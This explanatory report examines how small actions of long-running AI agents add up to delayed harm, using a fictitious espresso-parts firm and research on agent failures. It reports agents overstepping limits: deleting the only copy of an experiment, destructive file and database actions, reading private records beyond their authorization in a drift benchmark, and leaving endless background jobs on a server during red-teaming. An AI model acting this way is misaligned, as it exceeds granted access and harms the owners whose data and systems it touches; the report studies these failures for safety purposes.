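# How small actions of long-running AI agents add up to delayed harm

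## What is a long-running agent, and when is harm from it delayed?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code, calling other programs over the internet or sending messages to other agents. It usually has a large language model at its core. A long-running agent pursues a goal through many such actions over hours, days or months, and carries something over from one task to the next. This makes it more useful than a program that starts afresh every time, but it also allows harm to build up slowly from actions that each look ordinary. People may notice the harm only weeks or months after it began.

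No sharp line separates agents from other AI systems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree with four components: how hard and varied the system's goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it handles unexpected situations, and how far it can work without human help. For example, a car that drives itself under certain conditions can do more without human help than a car that always needs a driver.

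### An agent in a small firm

A fictitious firm of eight people sells spare parts for espresso machines through its own website. On 1 March the owner asks an agent to answer emails, maintain the web shop's code, and buy stock. The owner gives it a short instruction to keep customers happy and costs down. The figures for the firm are also fictitious.

A step is a single action by the agent, such as opening an email, editing a file, sending a message or placing an order. The trajectory is the whole sequence of steps, together with their effects. At 300 steps per working day, the trajectory from March to the end of May contains nearly 20,000 steps.

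The agent spends much of those three months waiting. Kiran Prakash of the software consultancy Thoughtworks describes a similar case in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026). His example agent starts when stock of a part falls below its reserve level. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. In the meantime the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or fail to reply. The agent works in short bursts, and each burst depends on what the agent saved from the one before.

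Little of this is visible in single actions. Anthropic used its model Claude to rate 998,481 actions that agents had taken through the company's public programming interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way. On that interface, however, Anthropic could examine each action only in isolation and could not reconstruct how the actions fitted together over time, so these figures don't show whether whole trajectories were safe.

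### What the agent carries between tasks

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, starts from the ordinary arrangement, which it calls episodic. The agent receives a task, uses its tools, delivers a result and resets. A chatbot without a memory feature works the same way, since each new conversation carries nothing over from the last. A designer can then argue that the agent is safe one episode at a time, by showing that the current prompt is clean and the current actions are authorized.

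The argument fails once an agent has persistent state, which is anything that outlasts one episode and can influence a later one. Memory is the obvious example, but Ding and colleagues also count permissions, login credentials, lists of open tasks, commitments to outsiders and the conditions that trigger an action. By the end of May, the firm's agent might hold the following:

| Kind of persistent state | In the firm | Effect on later steps |
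|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note from March that the owner prefers the cheapest courier | Fixes the courier for every parcel, urgent ones included |
| Credentials | A login for a supplier's ordering portal | Opens the portal long after the order that required it |
| Code and scheduled jobs | A script that updates shop prices every night | Runs whether or not anyone remembers it |
| Commitments | Three open purchase orders and a promise of a refund | Oblige the firm to pay |
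| Triggers | A rule to reorder gaskets when fewer than 200 remain | Starts a purchase that no person requested |

A firm would want most of these entries, since an agent that forgot its open orders would be useless. None of them is a fault, but each preserves a past judgment, and the agent may act on it without anyone checking whether it still holds.

Persistence also determines which agents count as long-running. Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" if it keeps its identity across sessions or restarts, maintains lasting state that it can change, and uses that state in later actions. An agent that wakes once a day can meet all three conditions, while one that runs continuously but clears everything between requests does not. Most software for running agents leaves the agent idle until the next request, and some wakes it on a schedule to go through a checklist. The Laude Institute's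 open-source *Headlong* (2026) keeps the agent generating thoughts even when no message arrives. The firm's agent could work in any of these ways and still keep its supplier login from March into May.

Research on such systems has concentrated on storing and recalling state. Of the 435 works, Ding and colleagues found that 269 dealt with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, while 27 offered any mechanism for rolling back decisions based on it. None reported how well recovery worked after the state had become corrupt, or what resources it took. Ding and colleagues call these counts scoping estimates rather than a census, but they searched specifically for work on rollback and control, so a narrow search is less likely to explain the shortage.

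### How long agents run

These agents reached the mass market in 2026. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Dots as always-on agents that take on ongoing responsibility. Each Dot has its own computer and access to the apps that the user connects. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*, a Dot can carry the context of a project from one channel to another and sign in to websites with saved passwords that the underlying model does not see. When it has no task, it does background research in a read-only mode, without sending messages or changing anything in the apps. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* places Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark in the same class because they also keep running after the user closes the app or locks the device.

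OpenAI requires explicit consent before a Dot changes a password or permanently deletes data, as Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reported at the launch. A rule like that can stop a step that is dangerous by itself, but an order for forty extra gaskets is not dangerous by itself.

Running times vary enormously with the setting. At Monks, the agency business of S4 Capital, some coding agents work unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours and larger projects take several days, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. Staff write the requirements beforehand, and the agents test and review one another's code. These details come from Wesley ter Haar, the firm's chief AI and revenue officer, who also said that agents had worked for that long without making mistakes. That last claim deserves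 caution because the company is praising its own workflow, and a fault in code can go unnoticed for much longer than 48 hours.

Anthropic measured a far larger population, the interactive sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work between a start and a stop lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These data stop in early 2026 and cover sessions with a user present, so they do not contradict the account from Monks.

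Discussions of AI progress most often cite a third figure, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated this at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. As Anthropic points out, the figure describes the difficulty of the task in human working time, not how long the model runs. A model may finish five hours' worth of human programming much sooner, while Prakash's purchasing agent needs more than three weeks for something that might take a clerk an hour of actual work.

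For delayed harm, the total time over which an agent operates matters more than either number. An agent whose turns last 45 seconds can still collect logins, notes and scripts over three months, if they persist from one turn to the next.

### Delayed harm

The idea is older than these products. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, define a delayed harm as "a harm whose cause has a non-immediate impact". They expected more of it as systems gained in four characteristics, all of which the firm's agent has to some degree:

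- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it. The owner asked for parts in stock and left the method open.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Orders go straight to the supplier.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it for one measurable objective, for instance as few missing parts as possible.
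- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time. This week's order changes what the agent has to buy next month.

Chan and colleagues add that even systems that make only low-stakes decisions can cause such harm. Each action may seem inconsequential, yet "in aggregate, the outcomes can be destructive, long-lasting, and hard to fix". The claim that individually acceptable actions can add up to harm needs its own argument, and in 2023 the support for it came mostly from analogy. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. They also point to social media, while acknowledging evidence on both sides about its effects on mental health and political polarisation.

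Their paper was therefore a forecast, since they wrote that systems able to make decisions in open-ended environments over long periods, without human intervention, had not yet been widely deployed to the public. They considered the objection that such systems might fail too often for anyone to want them, and replied that commercial pressure would outweigh the failures. Dots, Muse and Gemini Spark support the forecast about deployment, but the forecast about harm needs separate evidence from experiments and recorded incidents.

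The definition also has a practical gap, because "non-immediate" covers both an hour and a decade and does not separate damage that happens late from damage that people discover late. Shavit and colleagues give a hypothetical case of late discovery. A user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The purchase did all the damage in one step, and anyone who had looked at that step would have seen it. Damage that accumulates slowly is harder to catch because no single step stands out.

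### Three moments

It helps to mark three points on the calendar. The first contributing step, at time *t*₁, is the earliest step without which the later harm would have been smaller or absent. At time *t*₂ a given measurement could first show that harm is building. At time *t*₃ someone feels the harm. Two intervals follow:

detection horizon = *t*₂ − *t*₁

warning time = *t*₃ − *t*₂

Suppose that on 9 March a customer complains about a missing gasket, and the agent adds ten per cent to the next order. It does the same for other parts in the following weeks, always within the owner's spending limit. On 30 May the firm cannot pay wages because too much of its cash has gone into stock. A weekly comparison of stock with sales would have shown the imbalance from 6 April. With that measurement, the detection horizon is 28 days and the warning time is 54 days. If the owner relies on quarterly accounts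 that arrive on 10 June, the detection horizon is 93 days and the warning time is minus 11 days, because the accounts arrive after the firm has failed to pay wages.

The detection horizon therefore depends on both the harm and the measurement used to detect it. Even the weekly comparison needs four weeks, because a few extra gaskets in March look like normal variation. The horizon doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the figures. An owner who leaves the weekly figures unread until mid-May has the same detection horizon but has wasted most of the warning time.

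The starting point is often the hardest of the three to identify. The larger order on 9 March was a sensible response to a complaint, and only later events made it a contributing step. To find it afterwards, the firm needs records of what information the agent had, when it had it, and why it acted, which Ding and colleagues call temporal accountability. From a list of orders alone, the owner can see that purchases rose but not which note or rule kept increasing them.

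### Five routes

Overstocking is one story among many that could unfold in the same office. The ways in which harmless-looking steps add up fall into five routes, which can also run together:

1. The agent's permissions and resources grow: the supplier login that the owner provided for one urgent order in March still works in May, alongside a company card and an administrator account that the agent acquired for other small jobs.
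2. Human supervision and skill weaken: the owner, who read every draft reply in March, approves fifty a day in May without opening them, and the colleague who once handled the ordering has forgotten which suppliers deliver late.
3. The agent moves away from its original goal: "keep customers happy" turns by degrees into "close every complaint the same day", and quick refunds replace the advice that customers were asking for.
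4. Hidden defects build up until something sets them off: a pricing script from April treats every amount as euros, and does no damage until the first order in Swiss francs.
5. The agent and other actors amplify one another: its larger orders lead the supplier's pricing software to raise prices, and the agent responds to the rising prices by ordering earlier and in larger quantities.

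## How can steps that each pass a check add up to harm?

When the espresso-parts firm overstocked, every order stayed within the owner's spending limit. Suppose the limit is €500 per order and the agent places 40 orders of about €375 each. Every order passes, but together they cost €15,000 that the firm needs for wages.

Each check covers one step and the information available when the agent takes it. Suppose each step may add at most *ε* to some quantity, and damage begins once the total reaches *T*. A trajectory that passes every check can then cause damage after *T*/*ε* steps. With a limit of €500 per order and €15,000 to spare, 30 orders are enough. Halving the limit to €250 only raises the number to 60. A more accurate check would not help either, because every order really is within the limit.

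Steps that each pass a check can add up to harm in several ways, and the total is calculated differently for each. The simplest is a sum, as with money. Steps can also combine with one another, leave something behind that does damage later, or cause more steps of the same kind.

### Summation

Suppose each of an agent's steps adds an error of one unit, either too high or too low, to some quantity, such as a stock level. If both directions are equally likely and the steps are independent, most of the errors cancel. The typical distance from the correct value (the root mean square) grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 10,000 steps it is about 100 units.

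If 52.5% of the errors go up and 47.5% go down, the average step has a bias of 0.05 units. The total bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, reaching 500 units after 10,000 steps. Random errors still spread the result by about 100 units on either side.

A small bias is hard to see at first. After 100 steps it adds up to 5 units, while random errors typically add up to 10. Both reach 20 units after 400 steps, and after 1,600 steps the total bias is twice as large as the typical total random error. An agent that changes a stock level ten times a day takes 160 working days to make 1,600 changes. Inspecting a single change could never reveal the bias, because one unit too many looks the same whether or not the agent tends to err in that direction.

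Such a bias can arise without any defect in the agent. Customers complain when a gasket is out of stock but not when there are too many on the shelf, so an agent that responds sensibly to every complaint will keep increasing the stock.

### Composition

Two permissions can together allow harm that neither allows alone. The firm's agent may pay invoices of up to €500. When a supplier changes banks in April, the owner also lets the agent update suppliers' account details. Each permission is reasonable, but an agent with both can send the firm's money to any account. A forged letter or a mix-up between two suppliers with similar names can then lead it to pay the wrong account. Accountants guard against this by giving the two jobs to different people.

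The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of permissions. With *n* permissions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 permissions form 45 pairs and 40 form 780. An owner who reviews 40 permissions one at a time checks none of those 780 pairs. Most pairs are harmless, but the owner doesn't know which ones are harmful.

In *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the result an unsafe action chain, in which individual actions may appear harmless while the chain does severe damage. They say existing defences mostly address training or single interactions. Much of the survey deals with attackers who build such a chain on purpose, but the number of pairs is the same when nobody intends harm.

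The steps that add up to harm can come from different actors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, finished the job and received a passing score. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost. The loss depended both on someone having kept only one copy and on the agent deleting it. Rahman and colleagues call every step in the run locally reasonable, but a careful reviewer would have asked what was in the directory, so the case is on the border between composition and an ordinary mistake.

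### Waiting

Some steps leave behind a thing that is harmless for now, such as a test account with a simple password or a scheduled job that nobody needs any more. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a dangerous leftover. In 90 days it takes 18,000 actions. The chance of at least one leftover is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^18,000 ≈ 0.83

or about 83%. It passes 50% after 35 days. Yet an inspector who picks 100 of the actions at random has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong.

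Better checking delays the rise in risk. If a check catches nine leftovers in ten, the chance that at least one is present after 90 days falls to about 16%, and it takes 900 days to reach 83% again. These figures assume that every action carries the same independent risk. They also cover only the presence of a leftover, not the damage it may cause. A leftover, which the psychologist James Reason would have called a latent condition, causes damage only when a further event sets it off.

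### Self-reinforcement

In the fourth form, the result of one step makes the next one larger. Say an agent's orders grow by 2% per cycle because larger orders lengthen the supplier's delivery times, and the agent orders more when deliveries take longer. After 35 cycles the orders have doubled, since 1.02^35 ≈ 2. If the agent had instead added 2% of the original order each time, they would have grown by only 70%. After 350 cycles, orders would be about 1,000 times their original size instead of eight times, although the firm would run out of cash long before then.

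How soon a check catches this depends on what it compares each order with. A rule that limits each order to 5% above the previous one never fires, while a rule that limits each order to 50% above the March order fires in the 21st cycle. Both rules check one order at a time, but the second also takes into account where the trajectory started.

### The forms behind the five routes

| Route | Main form | In the firm |
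|---|---|---|
| Growing permissions and resources | Composition | Each new login forms a pair with every old one |
| Weakening supervision and skill | Biased summation, then self-reinforcement | Every order the agent handles is one the colleague does not practise; the less she remembers, the more the owner leaves to the agent |
| Movement away from the original goal | Biased summation | Complaints keep pushing toward faster refunds |
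| Hidden defects | Waiting | The pricing script works until the first order in Swiss francs |
| Feedback with other actors | Self-reinforcement | Larger orders raise prices, and rising prices lead to earlier orders |

Real cases combine these forms. For example, the supplier login from March is a leftover, and it also forms a dangerous pair with a company card as soon as the agent receives one.

### How this differs from one wrong step

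Long tasks also fail for the more familiar reason that each added step is another chance for error. If a task has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and a single wrong step ruins the result, the agent succeeds only 37% of the time. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of failure in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, where a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions. They recommend judging the process as well as the final output.

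The formula is the same as for waiting, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ in whether a competent reviewer could have objected at the time. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if the agent commits to a decision that changes something, the decision is wrong on the evidence then available, and it leads away from every path that could still solve the task. A good check would stop such a step, but it would let through a script that treats all amounts as euros in a month when all customers pay in euros.

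Rahman and colleagues applied this definition to 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated a computer through a terminal or analysed biological data. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. In 588 runs, 23% of the total and about 43% of the failures, the agent failed without any single decisive mistake. The other failures, a small majority, had an identifiable first mistake.

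The 588 runs are the most direct evidence that agents can fail by accumulation, but failing a benchmark task is not the same as harming someone. In some of the runs, the annotators may also have overlooked a mistake, or the task may have been too hard. And the runs averaged around 30 steps in the two larger sets of tasks, while the firm's agent takes 300 a day.

After an agent's first mistake, more usually followed. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This resembles self-reinforcement, but it begins with a step that a good check would have caught. Part of the increase may come from difficult stretches of a task, where several steps in a row are likely to go wrong anyway.

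Better checks on single steps should therefore prevent many plain failures, but current models are poor at checking steps. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models to find the first mistake in failed runs, and the best scores were 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. They then trained a much smaller model, Scout, to do this. When Scout chose among several attempts at the same task, success on one terminal benchmark rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. But even a perfect version of Scout would have no first mistake to find in a run without a decisive mistake.

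### Rasmussen: drift toward the boundary

Safety researchers described how small steps add up to harm in human organisations decades before software agents existed. Jens Rasmussen, an industrial risk researcher, gave the classic account of this drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). The paper describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

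People constantly vary how they do their jobs, and Rasmussen compares these variations to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort to avoid overload. Together, these two pressures move work toward the safety boundary without anyone having to intend it, which is an example of the summation with a bias described above.

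Rasmussen also explains why people don't notice how close they are to an accident. A hazardous plant has several defences, so a breach of one has no visible effect. How far one person can safely go depends on which other defences colleagues have already weakened, perhaps in another department and years earlier. His example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries carried excess loads, and the ship took too many passengers, all of which reduced its stability. Operations managers had moved the ship to a different route and put its crew under time pressure, which changed how they docked. Each decision saved money or time locally, but the harm came from the combined decisions of many people, none of whom could see the whole.

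Rasmussen concludes from such cases that if an extra safety measure had prevented the final trigger, another trigger would very likely have caused the accident later. His evidence includes court reports on the Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl disasters. These cases don't include organisations that drifted and then turned back, so we can't tell from them how often drift ends in an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation that reproduces the drift he described. This supports the coherence of his account, but the simulation is built from his concept, so it isn't evidence of how common the pattern is.

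The analogy with agents holds only in part. The pressure to cut costs carries over easily, since the owner wrote "costs down" into the agent's instruction. But software doesn't get tired, so an agent doesn't automatically seek less effort, although a limit on computing time might have a similar effect. Rasmussen's preferred remedy also relies on human learning, because he wanted organisations to make the boundaries visible and let people develop skill in working near them. An agent will not learn from a near miss unless something records it and brings the record into later tasks.

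### Vaughan: the moving standard

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Rubber-like O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas burned through. NASA had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights for years. The presidential commission on the accident reported that managers had broken internal rules, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct.

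Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts that she changed her mind about the Challenger accident in the thirteenth month of her research. She compared the three most controversial alleged violations with NASA's written procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules. She eventually concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct", and that the people involved had come to regard as normal what outsiders later saw as deviant. She named this process the normalization of deviance.

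It worked through repeated success. Engineers added heat-resistant putty as a further seal, and because the shuttle kept returning, the fixes appeared to work, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* relates. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, distinguishes three kinds of warning that lost their force:

- Mixed signals came when a flight with damage preceded one with less damage or none.
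- Weak signals came from circumstances so unusual that engineers did not expect them again.
- Routine signals came so often that they looked like proof of normal operation.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan describes the events that led to the Challenger launch as "an incremental descent into poor judgment". NASA's Flight Readiness Review was a demanding check. It had four tiers, was open to everyone involved and encouraged people to challenge one another. But the reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, and each accepted risk became part of the basis for the next assessment, so the review repeatedly approved the pattern of accepting risk. The night before the launch, contractor engineers objected that the cold might affect the O-rings, but they lacked the data to persuade the managers.

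Rasmussen explains why work moves toward a boundary. Vaughan shows how people can also move their idea of where the boundary is, much like the rule that compares each order with the previous one. But the drift has limits. NASA always stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, and only ambiguous problems failed to stop them. This happened again with *Columbia*, which was lost 17 years after *Challenger*, when NASA had accepted damage from falling foam for years.

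The NASA analogy fits the people around an agent much better than the agent itself. An owner who has approved hundreds of harmless requests is in much the same position as NASA's managers after two dozen safe flights. Vaughan traces the decisions at NASA to budget politics, a culture of meeting schedules, and loyalty to hierarchy and procedure, and much of this has no equivalent in software. An agent has no career to protect, and if it starts each task afresh, it has no memory of earlier successes to reassure it. Precedent can influence it through persistent state, such as a note that a shortcut worked last time. Such a note is easier to change than a culture because the owner can read and delete it.

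### Do errors cancel, and do agents correct themselves?

This may seem too pessimistic, since errors in opposite directions cancel and an agent can notice a problem and fix it. The arithmetic supports this objection more than one might expect.

If the agent with a bias of 0.05 units per step also removes 1% of its accumulated deviation at every step, its average deviation levels off at 0.05/0.01 = 5 units, where removal equals addition, with a random spread of about 7 units. Without correction, the average deviation after 10,000 steps was 500 units, with a spread of 100. Even weak correction is enough to keep the total bounded however long the agent runs, so long operation alone does not make harm inevitable.

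That result depends on several conditions, and each can fail:

- The agent must measure deviation from the original goal. If it compares each order only with the one before, it has nothing to pull it back to where it started.
- The measurement must be right. As Rasmussen puts it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." If the agent's reading is 20 units too low, the deviation settles at 25 instead of 5.
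- Correction must continue. If it stops after 5,000 steps, the remaining 5,000 add another 250 units. Rasmussen makes the same point about safety campaigns, which work only as long as they keep up the pressure.
- The agent must be able to undo the effect. It can cancel an open order, but it cannot restore data that had no backup.

The other three forms need different corrections. Dangerous pairs do not cancel, so someone has to withdraw one of the two permissions. Leftovers stay until someone looks for them and removes them. In the example above, the agent creates one every 50 days on average. If clean-ups remove each one after an average of 30 days, about 0.6 will be present on average, compared with an expected 7 after a year without cleaning. The trigger can still arrive before a clean-up. Self-reinforcing growth requires a correction stronger than the growth. If the growth is 2% per cycle,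 a 1% correction only delays the doubling from 35 cycles to 70.

The best current evidence on whether agents correct their own mistakes is mixed. Rahman and colleagues found that, among runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent never recovered in 69.5% and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own error in only about one in seven runs.

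Whether agents correct their mistakes seems to depend heavily on feedback from their environment. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks, because they had no comparable feedback to confirm a repair.

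Rahman and colleagues describe these findings on recovery as directional because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study. Most of the runs also came from models released in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may notice more of their own mistakes, although noticing them was not the main difficulty for the computer-use agents.

Some harm cannot be corrected afterwards. In a separate audit of the same runs, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, most of which destroyed files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and the agent had acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases. Irreversible, destructive actions were rare among the runs that passed, occurring in between 3 and 14 of them, depending on which of two AI judges assessed the actions.

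The firm's agent gets both fast and slow feedback. If it breaks the pricing script, a test can fail within minutes. If it orders too many gaskets, no test fails and no customer complains, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the quarterly accounts arrive on 10 June.

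## How do an agent's permissions and resources grow?

The owner of the espresso-parts firm will learn from the quarterly accounts on 10 June that there are too many gaskets on the shelf. The accounts do not list the supplier login from March, which still works and costs nothing to keep. This login is a standing permission, meaning access that stays valid after the task that required it has ended. A standing permission does no damage by itself, but it determines how much damage a later mistake or a thief can do. An agent that works for months tends to collect more of them, because people grant access to solve an immediate problem and see no pressing reason to withdraw it afterwards.

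### How access accumulates

An agent inherits access when it runs under an account that a person or another program already uses. If the owner installs the firm's agent on the office computer and stays logged in, the agent can read the payroll files from the first day, even though nobody asked it to deal with wages. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, works this way on a personal computer. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues note in *Agents of Chaos* that by default it can reach every local file, credential and service. Inherited access can also grow without any change to the agent. When the owner's account gains access to the tax portal, the agent gains it too.

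New integrations add access one tool at a time. In April the owner connects the agent to the courier's tracking system. In May the owner connects it to the accounting program so that it can match invoices to orders. Each connection solves an immediate problem but often gives the agent more access than the problem requires. The accounting program, for example, may offer only full access or none.

Other grants are broad because narrow ones take more work. To let the agent read only suppliers' invoices, the owner would have to set up a separate mailbox and redirect the invoices to it, whereas granting access to the whole existing mailbox takes one click. An owner tired of approving requests one by one may also permit a whole category at once. Larry Kovalsky, a director at the security company Netskope, says access grows through inheritance, integration and convenience, and that no process evaluates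 the total access. However, he works for a vendor and gives no measurements of how fast access grows.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting an AI system's access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval. Because the survey collected managers' answers and did not count permissions, it shows that organisations delegate more than before, but not how much access a typical agent holds.

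Grants also pile up because organisations rarely withdraw them. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Meanwhile, people come to depend on the agent, and any restriction might break something that works.

Ding and colleagues found far more research on how agents accumulate persistent state than on how they relinquish it, and the same imbalance applies to permissions. They warn that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse, and that nothing in an agent built on a language model prevents it from acting on an expired permission. One of the rules they propose for persistent state is that its scope must not expand. A long-running agent needs something to enforce that rule. Their survey covers research papers, and many ordinary login systems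 can already make a credential expire. But somebody has to choose a short lifetime, and each expiry interrupts the agent's work.

### Resources that stay behind

Resources accumulate much as permissions do. Suppose the firm's agent saves a 2 GB copy of the shop's database every night. From March to the end of May, the 92 copies fill 184 GB. The agent also opens accounts on four websites to compare courier prices, and two of them start charging a monthly fee when the free trial ends. It writes the supplier password into a script that checks delivery dates overnight. When the owner changes the password in May, the script fails and the delivery dates disappear from the shop, so the owner avoids changing passwords after that.

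Shapira and colleagues saw real agents leave such things behind. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents fail. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, had email, a chat platform and 20 GB of storage, and could run any command. In one set of trials, the researchers tried to draw the agents into endless loops.

In one trial, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor the file in case it went out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced that the setup was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly answered that they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left the two scripts running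 and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In another trial, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages. They did so for about an hour and designed a coordination protocol that no one had requested. They then shut down the scheduled jobs that relayed the messages. Flux had also scheduled a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Shapira and colleagues conclude that short conversational requests had led to permanent changes on the owner's server.

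The same study contains evidence against a general tendency to expand. When the researcher asked Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing changed, it waited about three minutes, found nothing new and stopped. The agents rarely scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to, and usually asked for detailed instructions even when they had permission to act alone. The researchers were also trying to cause trouble, on a setup that didn't follow OpenClaw's own security recommendations. They wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often. The leftovers all came from requests with no stated end. People who ask for monitoring seldom say when it should stop, and Ash let it run indefinitely.

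### From 10 pairs to 190

The firm's agent starts in March with five permissions: to read email, send email, edit the shop's code, view sales and order stock. By the end of May it has 20. Harm can require two or three permissions at once. Over this period, the number of possible pairs rises from 10 to 190, and the number of possible triples rises from 10 to 1,140.

Some pairs of permissions give an agent access that isn't on any list of its permissions. Many websites let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, so an agent that can read the mailbox and open web pages can get into most of the firm's online accounts, including ones whose passwords the owner never gave it.

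An owner can limit the number of permission pairs by making new permissions expire. Suppose each of the 15 permissions that the agent gained over 13 weeks had expired after two weeks. The agent would then hold about two of them at any time, along with the original five, and those seven permissions would form 21 pairs.

### The Authorization Drift Benchmark

In the examples so far, people granted most of the access. An agent can also exceed its authority on its own, because extra data or another tool looks useful for the user's goal. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this authorization drift and presents a benchmark to measure it. In one example, which involves no attacker, an agent has to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it received is enough for the job, but the agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve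 the draft.

Cao and colleagues define an agent's authorization boundary by the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task, and how long it may continue. They count a run as drift if the agent takes at least one step across that boundary in pursuit of its goal, without an outside instruction to do so.

The benchmark has 648 tasks in seven domains, including finance, security and office work. Each task is meant to be achievable within the boundary with some effort, but also to have several easier shortcuts outside it. As the agent works, the results of its permitted steps contain details that make a forbidden next step look natural. Unlike a prompt injection attack, where someone hides commands in the text that an agent reads, these details contain no instructions.

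Cao and colleagues collected 25,207 trajectories from 13 models. A program compared each tool call with a list of violations, and a language model judged whether the agent had finished the task. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Finished the task | Crossed the boundary | Finished without crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
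| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

No model combined a high success rate with little drift. The models that finished over 90% of the tasks had drift rates between 0.43 and 0.61. Ministral-3-14B finished the most tasks without crossing the boundary, though it finished fewer tasks overall than the leading models. Llama-4-Maverick rarely crossed the boundary, mostly because it finished few tasks.

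The shortcut was usually avoidable. On 86% of the analysed tasks, at least one of eight models finished at least once without crossing the boundary. Each model's rate of overstepping was also stable, with a standard deviation below 0.02 over four repeated runs. If one of the three models with the highest rates overstepped on a task at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of its runs on that task.

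Reading too much data was the largest part of the drift for every model. This usually happened fairly early in a run, while agents tended to expand the task, continue too long or use forbidden tools in the second half. Cao and colleagues linked these violations to data-protection and security rules in the European Union, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong. They most often cited the EU's principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what a purpose requires, but they do not claim that any run broke the law.

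Splitting the agent into one component that planned the work and another that carried it out offered little help. The drift rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but among the runs without drift, the share in which it finished the task also fell, from 94% to 23%. Much of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from the agent accomplishing less.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test and warn against reading its drift rates as estimates for everyday use. Two models each tried every candidate task four times, and the researchers kept a task only if at least two of the eight attempts took a forbidden shortcut. One of these models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest drift rate of all 13 models tested. The selection may have favoured tasks on which that model oversteps.

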